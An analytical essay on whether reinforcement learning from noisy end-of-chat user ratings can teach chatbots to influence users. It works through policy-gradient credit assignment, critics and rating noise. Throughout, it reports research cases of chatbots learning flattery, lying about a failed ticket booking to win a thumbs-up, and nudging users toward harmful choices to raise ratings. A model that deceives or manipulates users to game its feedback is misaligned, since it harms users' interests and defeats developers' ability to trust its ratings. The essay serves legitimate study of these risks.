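# Whether noisy conversation-level ratings can teach a chatbot to influence its users

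## The argument and the training setup it is about

A chatbot is a language model, a program that continues text, adjusted by its developer so that its continuations read as helpful replies. The model first learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Developers then usually pay annotators to judge its replies, and use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the well-judged replies more likely. Some developers also want to train on scores from the people who use the product, such as thumbs up, star ratings or answers to a satisfaction question at the end of a chat. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), this feedback is appealing because it costs the provider nothing, training on it serves commercial goals such as platform usage, and it could fit replies to each person's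 tastes.

A rating records how a person reacted to a conversation. Better answers raise it, but so can flattery, a reassuring falsehood, or anything else that leaves the user in a good mood. Some researchers therefore worry that training on ratings will produce chatbots that influence their users' feelings and beliefs. A sceptic can accept that ratings reward such behaviour and still doubt that a chatbot would learn it from training, arguing that the signal is too faint and the ratings too noisy. Which side is right depends on quantities in the training step, such as how long the conversations are and how many the developer collects.

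### From a conversation to an update

In reinforcement learning the language model serves as a *policy*: a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given everything said so far. Suppose a conversation contains T replies from the model, and that the user or a paid rater then gives the whole of it one score, R. This is a *conversation-level reward*. The simplest way to learn from it is a method called REINFORCE, which computes the following *policy gradient* estimate from each conversation:

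ĝ = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), with t running from 1 to T

Here aₜ is the model's reply at turn t, sₜ is the conversation up to that point, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to that reply. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that the quantity after it rises fastest. Each term in the sum is the weight change that would make one reply more likely in the same situation. The factor (R − b) multiplies the whole sum, so it sets the size and sign of the total change.

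The baseline b is a typical score, such as the average over recent conversations. A conversation that scores above b makes all of its replies more likely, and one that scores below b makes them less likely. On a scale of one to five stars, R is always positive, so without a baseline even a terrible conversation would make its replies more likely, though by less than a good one would. As long as b does not depend on the replies, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one and an equal push on every reply cancels out. A well-chosen baseline also makes the update vary less from one conversation to the next. The developer averages ĝ over a batch of conversations, moves the weights a small step in that direction, and repeats the process with new conversations from the updated model.

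The sum has no separate terms for the user's messages. The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's reply probabilities and the user's message probabilities, and only the model's probabilities depend on the weights, so the user's drop out of the gradient. The user's reactions still affect training because they shape R and every later sₜ. Training can therefore strengthen a manipulative habit without any plan or theory of psychology inside the model, as long as the habit goes together with higher scores on average across the conversations in the data.

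Suppose a man asks a chatbot to review his plan for a bakery, in which the rent is higher than the sales he expects. In one version, the chatbot points this out, gives him a list of flour suppliers when he asks for one, and gets four stars. In another, it tells him he has an instinct for business that most people lack, never mentions the rent, supplies the same list, and gets five. If the baseline b is 4, the honest conversation produces no update, while the flattering one produces a factor of +1, which raises the probability of both the flattery and the supplier list. Another customer, who slept badly, might receive the same praise but leave three stars because a link did not work, which would lower the probability of the praise. If the choice of list doesn't affect ratings, the updates to it cancel out over many conversations, while the updates to the praise leave a net increase in flattery.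 The sceptic doubts that training includes enough conversations for that increase to show.

Developers seldom use the policy gradient in this simple form. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each example and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the same work, Carroll describes a repeated loop of collecting conversations, keeping those with the most and the least positive feedback, and training on them as good and bad examples. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge whatever the algorithm, because they trace it to flaws in the feedback. That is plausible for the incentive to manipulate, but the amount of data needed to learn it can differ a good deal between algorithms. The policy gradient has the advantage that one can write out and estimate every term.

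### An incentive and its realisation

Whether influencing the user increases the reward is a separate question from whether training finds and strengthens that behaviour. Much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to the first question as an answer to both.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally defines when a training objective creates an incentive to influence people. It models a person whose "cognitive state" can change during an interaction. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It corresponds to what the following sections call the *user state*, which is the user's mood, beliefs, preferences or trust at a given point in the conversation. A system influences the person if this state changes differently from how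 it would have changed had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the person.

Carroll and colleagues use the running example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The unconverted Bob rates the first exposure at −100, and the converted Bob rates each later exposure at +100. If every step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the total for converting him is zero after two steps and positive from the third. If the final Bob scores everything in retrospect, the initial −100 disappears, and converting him is optimal even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method of training language models on human preferences to this retrospective scoring, since annotators judge an output after reading it. A rating at the end of a chat fits the description at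 least as well, because the chat has just affected the person who gives it.

So the incentive exists if the model can influence its users at all. But the definition concerns optimal policies, and a developer with a finite number of conversations may not reach one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between an incentive existing and a learner acting on it. The paper studies systems that change the population they learn from, such as a news recommender that alters its readers' interests. An incentive is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would acquire the behaviour at a rate above chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A revealed incentive may still go unpursued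 because data or capacity are limited, because the learning problem is too hard, because stronger incentives dominate, or by chance.

Training on conversation-level rewards reveals the incentive to change the user. The factor (R − b) multiplies the gradient of every reply in the conversation, so an early reply that raises the reward later by changing the user gets credit for it on average. Scoring each reply alone and updating only that reply would hide such delayed effects, although it would still reward flattery that works immediately. The sceptic's claim is therefore that the incentive is present and revealed, but training on realistic amounts of data mostly fails to pursue it.

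*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, and lists limited data, insufficient training, low capacity and convergence to local optima among the reasons a system may not act on an incentive. It adds that a system whose outputs hardly affect people will probably have no incentive to influence them, because doing so would be impossible or not worth the effort. This is a stronger reason for reassurance if the effect on users is absent, since more data will not then bring out the behaviour, but if the effect is merely small, more data eventually will.

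### Who holds the argument, and its premises

The closest thing to a full statement of the argument concerns recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks learns to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. A forum post by zdgroff (2021), *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, questioned whether this was happening. He did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do it, but for the algorithms then available he expected any such gain to be "swamped by" noise and by the gains from showing people what they already like to click on. In a reply two days later, he added that changing what someone wants takes prolonged exposure, so an algorithm would have to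 recommend many videos along the way, and the reward from clicks on those videos ought to be far larger than the reward from whatever the person did differently afterwards. He wrote that he would find it "quite scary" if this reasoning were wrong, because people would then be much more vulnerable to current algorithms than he had thought.

Other pieces come from writers who do not draw the sceptical conclusion. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys *credit assignment* for language models, the problem of working out which steps caused an outcome, and starts from the observation that a single reward at the end says little about which step was responsible. Krueger and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues supply the general point that learners can leave incentives unexploited, yet both groups wrote to warn about manipulation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022),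 in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, hold that recommenders trained for long-term engagement have direct incentives to manipulate, and concede that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. None of these writers assembles the whole case for chatbots trained on ratings. The numbered version is a reconstruction:

1. One score per conversation says little about any single turn.
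2. Ratings are noisy: they vary for many reasons that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.
3. The model's effect on user state is small next to the differences in quality between its answers.
4. Learning to influence users therefore needs more conversations than training uses.

The conclusion is that the incentive mostly goes unrealised.

The argument depends most on premise 4. The first three premises are matters of degree, and each raises the number of conversations that learning requires. All three could hold while premise 4 fails, because a product with many users gathers a very large number of ratings. The "therefore" in premise 4 requires a calculation that the verbal argument omits, comparing the number of conversations required with the training budget.

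The reconstructed argument is also weaker for chatbots than the original is for recommenders. In a recommender, each slot holds one item, so a video that reshapes a viewer's tastes takes the place of one that suits their existing tastes, and the larger gain tends to crowd out the smaller one. A chatbot can give its best answer and add a sentence of praise, which barely lowers the answer's quality. The policy gradient can then push towards better answers and towards praise at the same time, and the first push does not cancel the second just by being larger. Differences in answer quality still add noise, because they make ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the praise. Something like the original crowding-out returns only when influence requires a worse answer, as when the chatbot doesn't mention the bakery's rent.

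The premises do not address whether the behaviour occurs at all. A policy gradient can only strengthen replies that the model has produced. Williams and colleagues note that their starting model was safety-trained and behaved almost unproblematically, and that new behaviour could come only from random sampling, so it was "not a given" that the model would learn to game its feedback. It did so within a few rounds, but the users were simulated and their ratings were much less noisy than real ones are likely to be. Rarity gives sceptics a further reason to expect slow learning, at least for elaborate manipulation. This reason is much weaker for flattery, which language models produce readily before any training on user ratings.

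### Direct appeal and influence through user state

An *influence behaviour* is something the model does that raises its rating by affecting the user rather than by answering better. There are two kinds, which need separate treatment. A *direct appeal*, such as flattery, raises the rating immediately. *Influence through user state* changes the user early in the conversation in a way that raises later ratings.

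In the simulated environments that Williams and colleagues built, a chatbot can win approval either directly or by first changing what the user does. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the failure. The chatbot gets an immediate thumbs up if it lies and says the booking went through. In another, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot can benefit from encouraging them. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it isolates the mechanism well.

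Direct appeal and lasting influence are hard to separate in real conversations, since praise may both please a user now and make the user more trusting later. In the 2021 forum thread, reallyeli asked whether training would still select an algorithm that served extreme political content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. He guessed that it would, because such content gets immediate clicks, which are enough to explain the behaviour. For a chatbot, the equivalent question is whether the rating would still have risen if the reply's effect on the user had not lasted until the next turn. If so, the behaviour is a direct appeal, even if it also has lasting effects on the user.

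Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" for delayed influence, where a recommender manipulates a person's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. Unlike a direct appeal, this kind of influence needs a long enough interaction, and the change has to last until the person gives a rating. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that no recommender can addict someone in a single step, but that rewards one step ahead plausibly contribute to the spread of clickbait and angry posts. Platforms have had to demote such content deliberately.

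The sceptical argument may therefore be weaker for direct appeals than for influence through user state. Premise 3, the small effect on user state, does not apply to a direct appeal, because the appeal raises the rating without needing any lasting change in the user. The noise in the ratings and the vagueness of a single score still apply, but both average out over enough conversations. All four premises apply to influence through user state. The model must first change the user, and that change must then affect the score, so a weak effect at either step shrinks the training signal.

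Longer conversations give the model more time to change a user, but they also give the user more time to notice. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model clickbait that wins a click now and reduces trust later. A system that optimises only the next click always serves it, while one that plans further ahead does not. Similarly, training can discourage a chatbot from lying about a booking if the user rates the conversation after reaching the airport and discovering the lie.

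## How one reward per conversation is shared out among its turns

Premise 1 is that one score per conversation gives little information about any single turn. In the bakery example, training needs many conversations to learn that the praise earned the fifth star and the supplier list did not. How much the premise helps the sceptic depends on how slowly training learns this, and on whether developers have a faster method.

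### Two ways to give credit

The update in the previous section multiplies every reply's term by the same factor, (R − b). Researchers call this a *trajectory-level estimator*, where a trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, here one conversation. A popular variant, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), runs the model several times on the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each run's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every turn of that run.

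A *turn-level estimator* gives each reply a factor of its own:

ĝ = Σₜ Âₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The factor Âₜ estimates the *advantage* of reply aₜ, which is the final score expected after the reply minus the final score expected before it. A second model, the *critic*, predicts both scores from the conversation so far. If the critic predicts 4.0 stars before the chatbot praises the baker and 4.3 afterwards, the praise gets a credit of +0.3. If the prediction is still 4.3 after the supplier list, the list gets no credit, whatever rating the baker leaves. The best-known method of this kind is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization).

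In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) point out that a critic doubles the size of what the developer has to train, and that accurate critics are hard to train for large language models. Methods without a critic are therefore attractive, and they work out what developers lose by using these methods when a task has many turns.

### Why routine turns add noise

Pernot and Retault call a turn *routine* if the final score has the same probability distribution whichever of its possible replies the model gives. Every other turn is *critical*. In their example of a program that repairs software, the choice of which file to change is critical because it affects whether the repair works. Once the program decides to look at the failing tests, its chance of success is about the same whether it runs all the tests or only the ones that failed. In a chat, the choice between a bulleted list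 and a sentence might be routine. The *decision density*, written ρ, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

A routine turn contributes nothing to the average update. Let c be the average of the factor (R − b) over all the ways the conversation could continue from that turn. Because the turn is routine, c is the same for every reply a that the model might give. The average update from the turn is then

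Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) × c = c × Σₐ ∇ π(a | s) = c × ∇ 1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π × ∇ log π = ∇π. The rest is the same cancellation that keeps a baseline from biasing the gradient.

In any one conversation, though, the two estimators treat the routine turn differently. With a perfect critic, the turn's advantage is exactly zero, so it adds nothing to the turn-level estimate. The trajectory-level estimator multiplies the turn's term by the conversation's (R − b), which pushes the model towards or away from a choice that made no difference. These pushes cancel over many conversations, but until then they add noise whose variance grows in proportion to the number of routine turns.

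If routine turns are added while the number of critical turns stays fixed, the total T grows but the average update stays the same size. The standard deviation of the trajectory-level update grows as √T, while that of the turn-level update does not grow. The turn-level estimator's advantage in *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the size of the average update divided by the update's standard deviation, therefore grows as √T. Since ρ is proportional to 1/T, Pernot and Retault write the result as ρ^(−1/2). In a chat of 12 turns of which only one affects the rating, this dilution would reduce the trajectory-level estimator's SNR by a factor of roughly 3.5.

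Zhang gives a worse figure. The signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times lower in a 100-turn task with a yes-or-no reward than in a one-turn task. This matches the growth in variance, so the loss is tenfold when measured in standard deviations.

The derivation relies on two conditions that real training may not meet. The model must still vary its replies on routine turns, because a model that always writes the same thing there adds no noise. The scores within a group must also differ. When either condition fails, the gap is smaller, so Pernot and Retault treat ρ^(−1/2) as an upper limit on what a critic can gain.

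The critic's accuracy also limits the gap. If its errors average to zero and have a variance of σ_ε² per turn, the gap scales only as 1/√(ρ + σ_ε²). Once the error variance is much larger than ρ, adding routine turns barely widens the gap. Errors that do not average to zero are worse, since they can send the update in the wrong direction. A critic that overestimates how much users like reassurance would train the chatbot to reassure them, even if their ratings did not reward it.

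### The Diluted Doors test

To test the prediction, Pernot and Retault built a small game called Diluted Doors, in which they could set ρ exactly. The player passes four points, each with four doors, only one of which is correct. After each door, the player makes L more choices between paths that all lead to equivalent places. The player's only reward comes at the end and is the fraction of doors it chose correctly. With L = 50, an episode lasts 204 turns, of which four matter, so ρ = 1/51. The player was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with only about 30,000 weights.

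The first experiment compared the two estimators before any training, using an exact formula for the critic. The turn-level estimator had 2.3 times the SNR of the trajectory-level one at ρ = 1 and 17.4 times at ρ = 1/51. As ρ fell, this ratio followed a power law with an exponent of −0.508, against the predicted −0.5. Routine turns can't explain the difference at ρ = 1, since there are none.

They then trained players until the average reward reached 0.9. At ρ = 1, both estimators needed about 77 training steps. At ρ = 1/51, the trajectory-level estimator needed 225 and the turn-level one 102. The SNR of their updates differed by a factor of 17 at the start of training, but the number of steps differed by a factor of only about 2. These factors need not match, because SNR at the start of training is not the same as learning speed, and the critic in this experiment was an estimate with its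 own errors.

The trajectory-level player learned the game from a single score at the end of each episode. At 16 episodes per step, it needed about 3,600 episodes to find four doors among 204 turns. This counts somewhat against a strong reading of premise 1, on which a single final score should give the learner almost no guidance. But the game was easier than a chat because the player's choices fully determined the score, whereas two users can rate the same conversation differently, and because a random player already picked the right door a quarter of the time.

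Counting training steps also makes the critic look better than it should, because the count leaves out the extra plays used to estimate the critic. Pernot and Retault continued the game eight times from every position the player visited, which adds more than 1,600 plays for a 204-turn episode. A developer can do this with a simulator but can't restart a real customer's chat from turn 3 eight times to see how it might have ended. With real users, the critic has to learn from the same end-of-chat ratings as everything else.

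The paper also did not test any language-model agent. Nobody knows what ρ is in real tasks, and the paper notes that routine turns can't be observed directly and change as the model changes. Few turns in a chat are probably exactly routine, since a clumsy sentence may lower the rating by a fraction of a star. If most turns matter, a critic should add little, according to the paper's analysis. But that analysis compares two estimators for the whole task. For a single influence behaviour, such as a remark in turn 2, the other eleven turns add noise whether or not they affect the rating. If they do affect it, they also add noise by changing the score that multiplies the remark's own term.

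### A remark in turn 2 and a rating after turn 12

An older analysis from the company DeepMind covers this second kind of noise. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, study tasks with three phases. The agent first does something that brings no immediate reward, then spends a long time on an unrelated activity that does bring rewards, and finally collects a reward that depends on what it did in the first phase. For the update to the first-phase behaviour, they derive approximately

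SNR ≈ ‖average update‖² / (Var[reward in the middle phase] × C + Var[update without a middle phase])

where C does not depend on the rewards. Their SNR is the square of the one used above, so it falls in proportion to the variance, not to its square root. When the middle phase brings widely varying rewards, that variance dominates the denominator, and the signal from the first phase drowns in it.

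In one experiment by Hung and colleagues, the agent first has to find a coloured square in a maze. It then collects apples for 30 seconds, and finally has to pick the square of the same colour from a line-up. When the apples were worth nothing, agents that gave enough weight to distant rewards learned to look for the square. They learned more slowly when each apple was worth a point and the number of apples was random. When the researchers raised the variance of the apple reward but kept its average the same, performance collapsed. Unrelated variation in reward during the delay was therefore enough to prevent learning, even though the delay alone was not.

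In a chat, the user gives only one rating, at the end, but the replies before it play the same part as intermediate rewards. Suppose the chatbot tells the baker in turn 2 that most advisers will not understand his vision, which makes him trust the chatbot more and adds 0.1 stars to the rating he gives after turn 12. Suppose also that each of the ten later replies moves the rating up or down by about 0.2 stars, depending on how good it is. Together, those replies give the rating a standard deviation of about 0.63 stars, six times the effect of the remark. With only one later reply, the standard deviation would be 0.2. Under the formula, having ten replies instead of one cuts the squared SNR by a factor of ten if nothing else varies. Averaging over a batch raises the squared SNR in proportion to the batch size, so ten times as many conversations would make up the difference.

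Suppose a chatbot makes a remark in turn 2 that builds the user's trust, then flatters the user in turn 12, just before the user rates the conversation. A trajectory-level estimator applies the same noisy rating to both turns, so the flattery gains nothing from being close to the rating, which the eleven earlier replies also affected. A critic can predict the rating from the conversation before turn 12, so that the flattery gets credit only for what it adds to that prediction. Crediting the remark in turn 2 is harder, because the critic's prediction has to rise by turn 3 to reflect the user's greater trust. If it doesn't, the remark gets credit only through the final rating, mixed with the effects of all the replies in between.

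Hung and colleagues responded with an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport. Their agent stores memories, and when it recalls one while predicting a reward, the algorithm passes credit directly back to the remembered moment, skipping the steps between. The more common remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a factor below one for every step that separates it from the action. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Discounting reduces variance by giving distant effects less weight, so it also weakens what the chatbot would learn about influence that is rewarded late.

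### What one score per episode guarantees

Asking users to score every reply can change the opinions the scores are meant to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a user interface with several stages, where repeated questions make users impatient and impatient users may judge the interface more harshly. The paper studies how well a system can learn from a single score at the end.

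Efroni and colleagues assume that the single score for a sequence of steps is the sum of a reward for each step. The learner observes the situation and its action at each step, but not the individual rewards. This is like having receipts that list the items bought but show only the total. With enough receipts, a shopper can work out the price of each item by finding the prices that best fit all the totals. Efroni and colleagues estimate the step rewards in the same way, using a least-squares fit, and add a rule that makes the learner try actions it has little data on.

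Efroni and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total by which the learner's scores fall short of the best policy's over K episodes. Their practical algorithm's regret is at most about S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Because this total grows only as √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. With a reward after every step, the best possible regret is about H √(SAK). The missing feedback therefore multiplies regret by up to S^(3/2) A √H, but regret still grows as √K. Part of that factor may come from the proof or the algorithm, since the researchers trace a factor of √(SA) to the method that makes the computation feasible, and they leave open whether anyone can improve the bound.

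A chat rating may not be the sum of separate rewards for each turn. For example, a user who gets eleven good answers and then a rude one may press thumbs down. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the rating is a sum. The learner gets a single yes or no at the end of each episode, which is closer to a thumbs-up button. The probability of a yes is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a weighted combination of features of the whole episode. The learner knows the features but has to learn the weights. The regret again grows as the square root of the number of episodes, with larger factors for episode length and the number of situations.

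The bound also contains a factor of √κ, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(q(1 − q)) and q is the probability of a yes. The value of 1/(q(1 − q)) is 4 at q = 0.5 and 21 at q = 0.95. When nearly every episode gets a yes, as with a chatbot whose users almost always press thumbs up, each label carries little information about what would have been better.

These theorems show that one score per episode is enough to learn from, at the usual rate in the number of episodes. They give no usable number for a chatbot, because both papers count situations and actions one by one, while practically every conversation is a new situation and the number of possible replies is enormous. Chatterji and colleagues also note that their main algorithm may be too slow to run without further assumptions.

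The guarantees hold for learners that explore deliberately, which the plain policy gradient does not do. Efroni and colleagues warn that where exploration is hard, the number of episodes the policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This is a better reason to doubt that ratings can teach influence than the vagueness of a single score, but it covers only some kinds of influence. It applies less to flattery, which needs only one sentence, than to a manipulative strategy that raises the rating only when the chatbot makes five particular moves in one conversation. If the chatbot makes each move with probability 0.1, the full sequence occurs about once in 100,000 conversations.

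A chatbot also can't see the user's mood, only the text. Zhang gives an example in which this makes credit impossible to determine. A hidden coin flip decides which action the system takes, the visible history is always the same, and the reward is always one. The data are equally consistent with the action raising the score by half a point on average and with it lowering the score by half a point on average. This is a problem when studying transcripts of human advisers, who may praise the customers who already sound cheerful. It is much less of a problem for a chatbot that learns from its own conversations, because the chatbot picks its reply at random from probabilities that depend only on the text. Among users with the same history, those who get praise are therefore no more cheerful on average than those who don't, so the two groups can be compared fairly.

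### Turn-level credit in practice

Experiments with language models support part of premise 1. Zhang cites one study in which PPO with a single reward per episode failed to learn good multi-turn behaviour, while a method that assigned credit more finely succeeded. In another, agents trained with episode-level credit became repetitive. Researchers have since published many methods that give each turn its own credit, which differ in the information about the task they require.

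Some methods need a measure of progress. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that builds a graph of the states an agent has passed through and credits actions that move it closer to a successful state. Others reward a search agent at each turn. An open conversation about a bakery has no agreed successful state apart from a high rating. The section on experiments covers training on a simulated user's emotional state, which provides a reward for each reply instead.

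A second group of methods compares repeated attempts at the same task. GiGPO (2025) compares the actions taken when several attempts reach exactly the same state. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), Fang, Lin and colleagues point out that exact matches are rare in complex tasks, so many states have nothing to compare with. They instead run the model eight times on each task and, at each step, average the results of all eight attempts, giving more weight to those whose current state has similar wording. Each action is credited with the difference between that attempt's result and the average. With this method, a language model with seven billion weights succeeded on 94.5 per cent of tasks in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 76.5 per cent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 79.8 and 67.2 per cent with GRPO. The extra computation added about 1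 per cent to the training time.

This method does not suit open conversation well. It needs several attempts from the same starting point, but eight customers who type the same first message are still different people, and customers who use similar wording may be in different moods. When the only reward is a final rating, the comparison mainly removes noise from earlier turns. Near the start of a conversation, all eight attempts look alike, so the average is close to the overall average, and a remark in turn 2 gets roughly the credit that a trajectory-level estimator would give it.

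A third approach is to ask a language model to judge the intermediate steps. This requires no fixed definition of progress, but the judge may be wrong. Intermediate checks are often unreliable outside chat too. Of the 42 methods that Zhang audited in full, 32 were designed for steps whose correctness nobody can verify directly.

Training a critic requires only the final score, so a developer could fit one to user ratings. Chen and colleagues trained a critic to predict the outcome before each reply and before each token (a word or piece of a word) within it. They combined the two kinds of credit so that turn-level credit sets the total for a reply and token-level credit divides that total among its tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent on their four tasks.

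| Task | GRPO, one score for the whole run | GiGPO, comparison at repeated states | VETTA, critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77.6 | 90.2 | 95.5 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 66.1 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with sparse reward | 28.7 | 63.8 | 84.9 |
| ScienceWorld, simulated science tasks | 38.1 | 40.2 | 52.2 |

Chen and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures for the first two tasks from the paper that introduced GiGPO instead of training those systems themselves. Where they report a spread, it comes from running the same trained model several times, so it leaves out variation between training runs.

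Turn-level credit helped in every row, and on Sokoban the model played well with it and poorly without it. But GRPO, which applies one score to the whole run, also taught behaviour spread over many turns. It raised the same language model's success rate from 14.8 to 77.6 per cent on the household tasks and from 7.8 to 66.1 per cent on the shopping tasks. In these tasks, good behaviour turns failure into success, a much larger effect than a warm remark has on a star rating. The results therefore bear on whether credit reaches the right turns, but not on whether a signal as weak as a rating's is enough to learn from.

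A critic does not guarantee better results. On a version of Sokoban with more frequent rewards, a PPO variant with a token-level critic solved 29 per cent of puzzles, while GRPO solved 61 per cent. But critics are starting to need less computing time. Chen and colleagues kept only the first two of the 28 layers in their critic, which cut its computing time on ALFWorld by 87 per cent and gave higher success rates than the full version.

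A program can check the outcome of each of these tasks. When a critic learns from user ratings instead, it learns which features of a conversation accompany user satisfaction. If users who have come to trust the chatbot give higher ratings, an accurate critic will predict a higher score as soon as their messages show that trust, and the remark that produced it will get the credit. Better credit assignment therefore helps the chatbot learn faster both to influence users and to give good answers.

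The critic may not speed up the learning of both kinds of influence equally. Chen and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.95 per turn, and shrink the critic's prediction errors by a further factor of 0.95 for each turn they are passed back. With these settings, a remark in turn 2 that raises the rating after turn 12 would get about 60 per cent of the rise as credit if the critic's prediction rose as soon as the user changed, and about 36 per cent if the prediction didn't change until the rating arrived. Flattery in turn 12 would get full credit for its effect. A trajectory-level estimator without discounting gives both full credit on average, but with more noise.

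## How noisy conversation ratings are

Premise 2, that ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour in question, is true. But "noise" covers three different things, and not all of them slow learning down. The first is *random scatter*, where the same user might give a conversation four stars on Monday but would have given it three on Tuesday. The second is *disagreement*, where some users like a chatbot that praises them and others find it smarmy. The third is *shared bias*, an error that most raters make in the same direction, such as giving an extra star to any reply that compliments them. All three make a rating a poor measure of how good the answer was, but only shared bias pushes training steadily in one direction.

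### What averages out

Let δ stand for the *rating lift*, the average rise in the rating that an influence behaviour causes. Let σ stand for the *rating noise*, the standard deviation of ratings from all other causes, including the quality of the answers. Suppose that praise has a lift of 0.1 stars and that σ is one star. A developer compares n conversations in which the chatbot happened to praise the user with n in which it did not. The difference between the two average ratings equals δ plus a random error, whose standard deviation is

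σ × √(2/n)

With 100 conversations on each side, this error is typically 0.14 stars, which is larger than the lift, so the developer can't tell whether praise helps. With 10,000 on each side, it is 0.014 stars, a seventh of the lift. The policy gradient makes the same comparison less efficiently because it must also average out the noise from every other turn.

Random scatter is part of σ, so its effect shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the lift of 0.1 does not. If the developer wanted ratings to measure usefulness, and praise makes no answer more useful, then the correct lift is zero and the whole 0.1 is error. More ratings make the estimate more precise but no closer to zero, so training teaches the chatbot to cater to a taste for flattery that users share.

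Disagreement between people also averages out, but only with more people, not with more ratings from each person. Suppose the amount by which praise raises ratings varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. If 40 paid annotators, chosen at random from the public, supply all the ratings, their average lift will typically differ from the public's by 0.3/√40, or about 0.05 stars, however many conversations each of them rates. With 10,000 users the gap is 0.003 stars. If people who enjoy praise write differently from people who don't, the model can also learn this difference and become more likely to praise those who enjoy it.

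### Who gives the ratings

Most users can leave without rating a conversation, so the developer sees ratings only from people who chose to give one. If all users are equally likely to rate, the developer just has to wait longer for the same number of ratings. But if some kinds of user rate more often than others, the average rating gives their opinions more weight.

Suppose 2,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 customers enjoy praise and rate a conversation 0.3 stars higher when it contains some, while the other 8,000 mildly dislike it and rate the conversation 0.1 stars lower. Across all customers, praise lowers the rating by 0.02 stars on average. Now suppose 5 per cent of the people who enjoy praise leave a rating, but only 1 per cent of the people who dislike it. The developer receives 100 ratings from the first group and 80 from the second, and in those ratings praise raises the score by 0.12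 stars on average. Training on them would teach the chatbot to flatter its customers, even though on the whole they would rather it didn't. The customers' disagreement would have averaged out if both groups had been equally likely to leave a rating, but self-selection turns it into a consistent error that more ratings would not remove.

A chatbot can also affect who rates. If the developer counts a thumbs up as +1, a thumbs down as −1 and no click as 0, a chatbot that asks cheerful users for a thumbs up will raise its average score without pleasing anyone more.

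### Feedback in users' own words

Asking for ratings can interrupt a conversation, so some researchers look for reactions in users' ordinary messages instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of chats. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. In 109 conversations, the researchers labelled every user message after the first as praise, as one of four kinds of negative feedback (such as repeating the request or correcting a mistake), or as no feedback.

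Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on the full set of six labels. The labels record whether and how a user reacted, which is easier to agree on than whether the reply was good.

More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative and praise was rare, so a developer who relies on praise has few examples of what earns it. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 26 per cent of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. An earlier prompt from a different group did much better on praise but got 30 per cent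 of all labels right, compared with 55 per cent for the new prompt.

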